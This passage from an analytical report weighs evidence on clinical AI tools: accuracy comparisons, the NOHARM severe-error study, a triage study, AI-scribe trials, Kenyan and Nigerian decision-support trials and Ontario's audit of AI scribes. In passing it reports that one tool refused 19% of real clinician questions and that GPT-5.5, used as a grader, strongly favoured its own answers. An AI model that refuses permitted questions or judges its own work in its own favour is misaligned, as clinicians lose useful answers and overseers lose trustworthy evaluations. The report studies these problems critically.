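OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians, ran the survey and paid the participants. None of the authors works for the company, although Patel and Jena had also worked with OpenEvidence staff on the *JAMA* study of its log. Jean Feng, the lead author, analysed the ratings according to a plan fixed in advance and without knowing which system was which. The team published the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check this study more thoroughly than NYU's.

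OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of those who completed it had an OpenEvidence account and may have been used to its style. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the others, so familiarity could explain part of the lead but not all of it.

Each team took its real questions from users of one of the tools it compared. Clinicians probably learn what each tool does well and choose their questions accordingly, which would give a tool an advantage on questions from its own users. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer.

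Home advantage can't explain the whole disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed every generalist model by at least 14 points on it in the NYU study. In Feng's, on 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy with a win difference of 14 points. (The two kinds of points are not comparable, but the direction is clear.)

AI graders' bias towards generalist models is unlikely to be enough to explain the NYU result, even though only the NYU team used such graders for HealthBench. Feng and colleagues had the three generalist models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the models often disagreed with the physicians about second, third and fourth place. But they mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best.

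The scoring method and the age of the software may matter more. The NYU graders scored each HealthBench answer against a fixed list of points, which penalises an answer for any listed point it leaves out, while Feng's physicians could decide what mattered. OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in the NYU study also dated from September 2025, nine months before those in Feng's, and the company may have improved its software considerably in that time.

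### Severe errors in difficult cases

A third team, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), measured how often an AI tool's advice could seriously harm a patient. Their preprint *First, do NOHARM*, updated in July 2026, uses 100 cases in which primary care doctors had written to specialists at Stanford for advice, plus ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the right answer.

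For these cases the team listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. Three physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient, which gave 12,747 ratings. An AI grader then checked which actions each answer recommended, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. An answer contained a severe error if it recommended an action that all three physicians considered severely harmful, or left out one they all considered vital.

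Palmer reports that four clinical-specific tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the generalist models. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have counted as a severe error in 37% of cases, so by this measure even the worst model's advice was better than none.

These percentages don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the scoring assumes that the doctor follows the answer exactly. A doctor who asks only which antibiotic to use may not need a reminder to book a follow-up visit, but the grader would still count the reminder as missing if it was vital.

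The results favour clinical-specific tools, but they don't necessarily support Elsevier's explanation that these tools have better sources. The generalist models scored higher when the researchers told them to give a complete plan. The same instruction lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because their makers had already built in careful instructions. The clinical tools kept their lead as a group, but part of their initial advantage may have come from instructions about the kind of answer a doctor wants rather than from a curated library. A hospital could write such instructions for a generalist model.

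Wu's team had no obvious reason to favour the clinical tools. Several of its members have worked as consultants or visiting researchers for Google or Meta, which make generalist models. The team tested some clinical products both by hand and through a direct software connection. The products scored lower when tested by hand, but the two kinds of test were run on different dates, which could account for some of the gap. The NYU team typed every question to OpenEvidence and UpToDate into a browser, so it may have underestimated what the tools can do, although many doctors use them that way.

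In a separate experiment, Wu's team had 101 US physicians each solve six of the cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI, so a generalist tool may be an improvement for a doctor whose hospital offers no clinical-specific one. However, doctors with AI scored lower than many AI systems working alone, because they often left out good suggestions. On these written cases, that supports Emanuel and Khosla's argument that keeping a doctor in charge can make the result worse.

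### ClinicalKey AI and the emergency triage study

Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI was not in the NYU study or Feng's, nor among the four clinical tools that Wu's team tested in full. Its performance can't be inferred from theirs, because even tools that work in similar ways can behave differently. In the NYU study, UpToDate refused 19% of the real questions and OpenEvidence at most 3%, although both search medical sources before they answer. OpenEvidence helped to develop ClinicalKey AI, but ClinicalKey AI's answers also depend on Elsevier's own library. Putting it through the NOHARM test, as four competitors have done, would be the most direct way to show how it compares.

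Goyal's evidence that generalist tools are dangerous is a February 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of a different task. In that study, an AI tool "under-triaged" 52% of emergencies, treating them as less urgent than they were. Goyal calls it "a generalist AI tool", but AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* identifies it as ChatGPT Health, which is for the general public.

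The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 patient scenarios that clinicians provided, according to Mayo Clinic Platform. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. It overrated the urgency of 65% of the nonurgent cases. It also advised patients with impending respiratory failure, or with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes), to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department. The safeguard for suicidal patients was less likely to activate when they named a method of harming themselves than when they didn't.

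Such mistakes are alarming in a product for patients. They are less relevant to clinicians, because a doctor who recognises diabetic ketoacidosis knows it is an emergency and has no reason to ask. The risk is greater for a clinician who doesn't recognise it, or for a nurse who uses such a tool to advise patients by phone.

Another study found that members of the public often get poor results from chatbots because they leave out important information. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that participants who consulted AI about a made-up case identified the condition only about a third of the time. Clinicians should get better results, since they know which symptoms to mention. But they have reason to be careful with ChatGPT Health too, because it made errors on 60 scenarios that clinicians had provided.

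The triage study can't show that clinical-specific tools are safer, because Goyal reports no results for those tools on the same scenarios. He also criticises a generalist tool for failing at a task that Elsevier rules out for ClinicalKey AI.

### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim in favour of clinical-specific tools is that some of them leave out fewer vital steps in difficult cases. This claim covers the four tools in NOHARM, and it would be premature to extend it to all clinical-specific tools. For the shorter questions that clinicians ask during a working day, the evidence conflicts. Feng's study had more graders, who were matched to the questions, and its data are public, but OpenEvidence ran much of the study. The NYU study was independent of the companies whose tools it tested, but it depends on 100 mostly unpublished questions. Neither study justifies a general rule that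 doctors should prefer one kind of tool.

The best tool may depend on the question. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, but takes tricky cases to a generalist model for a second opinion. Doctors in Elsevier's survey, by contrast, use clinical-specific tools mostly for clinical decisions and second opinions.

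None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of curated sources, which is central to Elsevier's case. That would require giving one language model the same instructions twice, once with a medical library and once with ordinary web search, and having blinded specialists grade the answers. To test whether citations help doctors catch mistakes, researchers would need a separate experiment that plants errors in the answers and counts how many the doctors find. Nurses also need a test of their own, because physicians did all the human grading in the NYU and Feng studies, and NOHARM's cases came from doctors.

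To support its claim of "over-reliance", Elsevier would also have to find out how often clinicians who use generalist tools act on wrong answers, and whether they would do so less often with a clinical-specific tool.

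## Trials and audits of AI in clinics

Half the clinicians in Elsevier's 2026 survey say AI is improving patient care today, and most expect it to save them time. Researchers have tested both claims in clinics, mainly with AI scribes and language models that check a clinician's decisions during the visit. Scribes save a modest amount of time and seem to leave clinicians less exhausted. Advice from a language model improves the records clinicians write, but a trial with more than 9,000 patients in Kenya found no clear improvement in their outcomes.

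### Minutes saved by AI scribes

The journal *NEJM AI* published the first two randomised trials of AI scribes in November 2025. In the first, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to three groups. For two months, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use a scribe called Nabla, and the third wrote notes as usual.

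Doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual-care group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 1.8% to 17.2%. Doctors with DAX saved 1.7%, which could easily be chance, since the interval ran from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more.

These averages cover all of a doctor's visits, although doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten. Suppose the whole Nabla saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, and that those notes would otherwise have taken as long as any others. The saving on each of them would then be:

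9.5% ÷ 0.295 ≈ 32%

Nabla may therefore save a lot of time on the notes it drafts, but a hospital that buys it will still get only the smaller saving unless its doctors use it more often than UCLA's did.

The second trial tested a scribe called Abridge with 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). All of them began without the scribe and received it in three waves, in random order. This stepped-wedge design let the researchers compare each practitioner's results with their own earlier results and with those of colleagues who were still waiting. The practitioners used Abridge for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the share of visits where a scribe was used at UCLA.

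A few extreme values had distorted the time records. After removing the top 0.5%, the researchers put the saving on notes at 0.34 hours in an eight-hour day:

0.34 × 60 ≈ 20 minutes

The interval for time saved per day runs from 15 to 26 minutes. A saving of 20 minutes is about 50 seconds per patient for a doctor who sees 24 patients a day, the average in Elsevier's 2025 report. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reports a saving of 30 minutes a day, which is outside that interval.

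Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, co-wrote a paper in the same journal on how much time scribes save. In a post republished by OncoDaily, he wrote that the three products in the two trials saved 7 to 22 minutes a day, but that some of these estimates may be too high because they rely on usage data from the record system.

In a third randomised trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke University used two scribes in turn. One saved about 3 minutes a day more than the other. The trial had no group without a scribe, so it is good evidence on which product is better but much weaker evidence on whether either is better than ordinary note-taking.

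| Trial and product | Compared with | Time on notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Usual care | 9.5% less | 0.23 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4, possibly chance |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Usual care | 1.7% less, possibly chance | 0.32 points lower on the same scale |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | Periods without the scribe | About 20 minutes a day less | 0.44 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5 |
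| Duke, two products | Each other | 3 minutes a day less with the better one | Lower with both, little difference between them |

The Wisconsin burnout score comes from a review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. The review also reports that professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points in the trial, an increase that could be due to chance.

Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56% (37 people) to 35% (23 people). This drop can be consistent with an improvement of only 0.44 points, because a small improvement moves many people below a cut-off when they start just above it.

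The drop in doctors' exhaustion doesn't seem to match the time they saved. Doctors with DAX saved no measurable time, yet their exhaustion fell at least as much as that of doctors with Nabla. One explanation is that listening to a patient without typing is less tiring, even if the note takes as long to finish. UCLA's doctors also rated their workload 30 to 40 points lower on a 400-point scale with either scribe, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance.

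The other explanation is that clinicians expected the scribe to help. Doctors know whether a scribe is running, and exhaustion scores come from questionnaires. The Wisconsin trial accepted only practitioners willing to use the technology, and the Duke clinicians were volunteers. People who wanted a scribe and got one may report feeling better partly for that reason. The fall in exhaustion is probably real, since it appeared in both trials with a control group, but its size is less certain than the tables suggest.

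Results without a control group are less reliable still. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, describes a project at several health systems in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after clinicians began using scribes. Some of those clinicians might have recovered anyway, because burnout was falling among doctors across the US.

Another 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled the studies of documentation time and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It estimated a small time saving, but the interval ranged from a large saving to a moderate loss.

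### Where the saved time went

Clinicians seem to have used little of the saved time to see more patients. A study in *JAMA* followed 1,809 clinicians at five US centres who adopted AI scribes and 6,772 who didn't. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation in an eight-hour day and 13 minutes less on the record system overall. RheumNow reports that they saw half a patient more per week.

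A clinician who works five full days and saves 16 minutes a day saves 80 minutes a week. If a visit lasts 30 minutes, half a visit takes about 15, so roughly a fifth of the saved time went into extra visits. The study was not randomised, and clinicians who were already speeding up may have been quicker to adopt a scribe. But the estimate is consistent with the Wisconsin result, and Singh also doubted that scribes would free enough time for extra visits to pay for the scribes.

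Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, the study's senior author, said the time savings were too modest to explain the reductions in burnout that earlier studies found. This is consistent with the DAX result at UCLA.

The remaining minutes could have gone into longer conversations, other work or an earlier finish, but the evidence for an earlier finish is weak. In Wisconsin, work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes a day after the researchers removed extreme values, and the interval around that estimate reached zero. At Duke, such work hardly changed.

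Some clinicians and patients describe better conversations. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed 10 of the 66 practitioners, who said they paid more attention to patients. The team also invited 856 patients to interviews, and the 20 who took part said their clinicians were more present and explained things more clearly. Patients who disliked the recording, or noticed no difference, had less reason to volunteer. The interviews did not measure how long anyone spent talking.

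After the trial, UW Health extended the AI scribe to 556 practitioners and cut the number using its older virtual scribe service from 250 to 35, which reduced its costs by $4.4 million. In this case, AI mainly replaced another way of getting notes written.

### Advice from a language model during the visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship, rather than a doctor. In January 2025 Penda gave a random half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. While the officer fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it in the background and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge. After acknowledging a red warning, the officer can change the plan or leave it alone.

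AI Consult combines features of tools that Elsevier puts in separate categories. It uses GPT-4o, a generalist model, but Penda gave the model instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own protocols, and built it into the record system.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which officers had the tool. After Penda began coaching officers to use it, the reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group than in the group without it.

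The researchers also calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. The two figures together give the rate of treatment errors without AI:

1 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 7.2 percentage points

7.2% ÷ 0.127 ≈ 57% of visits

By the reviewers' standard, officers made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it. But when two physicians read the same record, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error not much more often than expected by chance.

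The drop in errors found in the records may also overstate the improvement in care, because AI Consult prompts officers to add missing details to their notes. By the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group, compared with 490 in the other group. If an officer asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, a reviewer may count that as an error. A prompt to write it down would remove the error without changing the patient's care.

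Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 38% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Their answers may also be a poor guide to quality, because some patients seem to judge a visit by whether they get the medicine they wanted. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

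The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewers and helped to analyse the results, which is a reason to want an independent test.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that test almost at once. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports their randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Several Penda staff were among the authors, but researchers in Kenya and at the University of Birmingham led the work. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for two weeks. An expert panel decided in which cases treatment had failed.

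Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted result favors AI while the raw percentages do not because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

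The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The evidence on deaths and hospital admissions is even weaker. In the control group 17 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 14 in the AI group, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

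The headline of a press release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the university's partners, is *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). This claim is based on the judgment of experts who read 2,000 records and more often approved of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. The odds of an appropriate plan were 1.7 times as high with AI. But the prescriptions the researchers checked separately did not improve. Officers handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with AI and 46% without, again a difference that could be chance.

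The median visit in this trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The language model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15, so the savings may cover the cost of computing even if patients recover no faster.

Rare cases in which AI Consult prevents a missed diagnosis may matter more than its average effect. Njeri, a clinician, told NPR that she would have sent one child home if she had not used the tool (Michigan Public, 2026). Instead, she referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One such case in several thousand could be worth the tool's cost, but it would hardly change a two-week count of treatment failures.

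### Reviewers of records and doctors who saw the patient

A study in Nigeria shows most directly why a better record may not mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, so no patient depended on the AI's advice.

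The doctor then graded the health worker's two plans without knowing which came first. Because of a software error, doctors initially always saw the unassisted plan first, so the researchers dropped those patients from the grading, which left 491 of 660. Three academic physicians who had never met the patients also graded some of the plans from the notes.

The academics preferred the plans that health workers had revised with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect a significantly larger share of the patients who had these conditions.

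| Study | Reviewers who read only the records | Evidence from the patients themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Penda, early 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better, compared with 4.3%, possibly chance |
| Penda trial, April to July 2025 | More appropriate diagnoses and plans | Treatment failed for 2.2%, compared with 2.0%, no clear difference after adjustment |
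| Kano, 2025 | Better plans | Little or no improvement according to doctors who examined them |

An academic reviewer who reads only the record cannot know what the health worker failed to notice, such as a child's fast breathing, and neither can the language model. The model can turn the incomplete account into a tidy, consistent plan, which the reviewer will mark highly but a doctor who counted the child's breaths will not. When Abaluck's team gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

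All three studies took place where health workers have less training than doctors, which should give AI more room to help. But Penda's officers already worked under regular audits, so clinics with weaker supervision might gain more. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, but it would face the same problem with symptoms that nobody had written down.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher who commented on the NYU comparison, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Asked the same question, Adam Rodman said that nobody necessarily expects a reference work to do that. His point is fair when a doctor looks up a dose in OpenEvidence, but half of Elsevier's respondents say that AI is already improving care, and that claim needs evidence from patient outcomes. So far, it has support from reviewed records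 but little from outcomes.

None of this evidence comes from ordinary nursing. The only nurses identified in these trials are the five nurse practitioners in Wisconsin. The trials provide very little evidence on whether AI improves monitoring or wound care on wards.

### Rejecting bad advice and following good advice

Keeping a clinician in charge protects patients only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad. In Kano, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. Recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that helped.

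The plans didn't improve because the gains and losses cancelled out. If 50 of 100 recommendations would bring a plan closer to the doctor's and 50 would take it further away, health workers who follow a third at random adopt about 17 of each. The researchers had told the health workers that the advice might be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. Nearly all of them still found it helpful, so a clinician's satisfaction with AI advice is poor evidence of its quality.

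Clinical officers at Penda, by contrast, often failed to follow good advice fully. Agweyu's team had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red warnings. The experts rated 918 as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice the experts approved of, since they rated only 82 of the 1,000 warnings as neutral or bad.

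The two studies measured advice differently, which probably accounts for some of the contrast. Penda's experts judged the most serious warnings from the written record, while Abaluck's team compared every kind of recommendation with the plan of a doctor who had seen the patient. Neither study planted mistakes in the advice to count how many a clinician would catch.

Ignoring a correct warning can also cause serious harm. During the first weeks of the 2025 rollout, AI Consult recommended giving oxygen to an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and checking the child's breathing again. The infant died. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. In the group without access to the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after it logged several red alerts that the clinician was not shown. The researchers'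 review of safety reports found cases where AI Consult failed to prevent harm, but none where it caused harm.

Penda reduced the number of ignored warnings by having colleagues coach one another and managers tell each officer how often they left a red warning unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who could not see the warnings. A hospital that buys a similar tool without the coaching should expect a smaller drop.

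### Loss of skill

Many doctors worry that AI will erode clinical skills, especially those of trainees. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared examinations from before and after several centres introduced AI. It raised the concern that doctors who get used to AI's help become worse at finding growths without it.

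The study was observational and did not assign AI use at random, so its before-and-after comparison could show a decline even if the doctors were as skilled as ever. For example, doctors might find growths in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. If half of the patients are older before AI is introduced, the overall rate is 30%. If only a quarter of those examined without AI afterwards are older, the rate falls to 25%. Heavier workloads or tired staff could produce a similar drop. The finding is a better reason to run a randomised study than to conclude that AI has already made doctors less skilled.

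At Penda, officers with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool warned them. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among officers who could not see the tool's responses.

But the officers learned from the same software that graded them, GPT-4o, so they may have learned partly to write notes that it scores highly. They also still had the tool, whereas the concern about colonoscopy is how doctors perform without AI. Penda could test for both by switching AI Consult off for a random half of its experienced users and having physicians assess their next few hundred patients in person.

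The colonoscopy software looks for growths on the doctor's behalf and marks them on a screen, while AI Consult comments after the officer has made a choice. The first kind of help could plausibly weaken a skill and the second strengthen it, but the two studies are too different to support that conclusion.

### Ontario's audit of AI scribes

On 12 May 2026, the day Elsevier released its survey, the auditor general of the Canadian province of Ontario published a critical report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. Part of it reviews how the province chose AI scribes for doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health professionals.

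Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Medical professionals then checked the notes that the bidders' software produced. All 20 vendors that Supply Ontario later approved had made at least one kind of error.

The audit counts vendors rather than notes. As each vendor produced two notes, or 40 in all, its figures also set limits on how many notes were wrong:

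| Error | Vendors, out of 20 | Notes, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 | 9 to 18 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 | 12 to 24 |
| Missed key details about mental health | 17 (6 of them in both notes) | 23 |

The invented details included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included the phrase "no masses found", although nobody had said anything like that in the conversation. A doctor who later reads that line may believe a colleague has already examined the patient for lumps.

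Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate for everyday use, and they may have been harder than a typical visit. The software also predates the approved list, which took effect in April 2025. However, vendors produced the notes on their own premises and had to declare them unedited, but the auditor general warned that a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the result.

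Accuracy problems appear milder in studies of real visits, but these studies used less strict checks than comparing notes with recordings. Doctors in the UCLA trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Afshar and Baumann report an average accuracy score of 4.44 out of 5 for nearly 8,000 notes, but their project used a language model to judge note quality.

The auditor general mainly criticized the scoring. The accuracy of a vendor's notes counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Vendors needed 371 points for approval but had no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

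Supply Ontario accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, require evidence of bias testing and consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy and security more weight, saying the existing balance was appropriate. The auditor general also wanted scribes to make users confirm that they had checked each note. Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether that was feasible in future contracts.

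Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, answered that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had appeared during testing, according to CP24 (2026). Review by a doctor is a real safeguard, especially against a wrong drug name that the doctor reads minutes after writing the prescription. It works less well for omissions, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. Finding the errors in testing would be more reassuring if the province had rejected the vendors whose software made them.

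In Elsevier's white paper, Goyal cites the audit as an example of the dangers of AI misuse. Just before that, he warns that clinicians will rely on freely available tools for work "they were never designed to support", such as drafting clinical notes. But the products in the audit were AI scribes, which their makers designed to draft clinical notes and sold for use in clinics. The audit is therefore evidence that tools built for clinical work can also invent findings and record the wrong drug. It does not show that generalist tools are worse.
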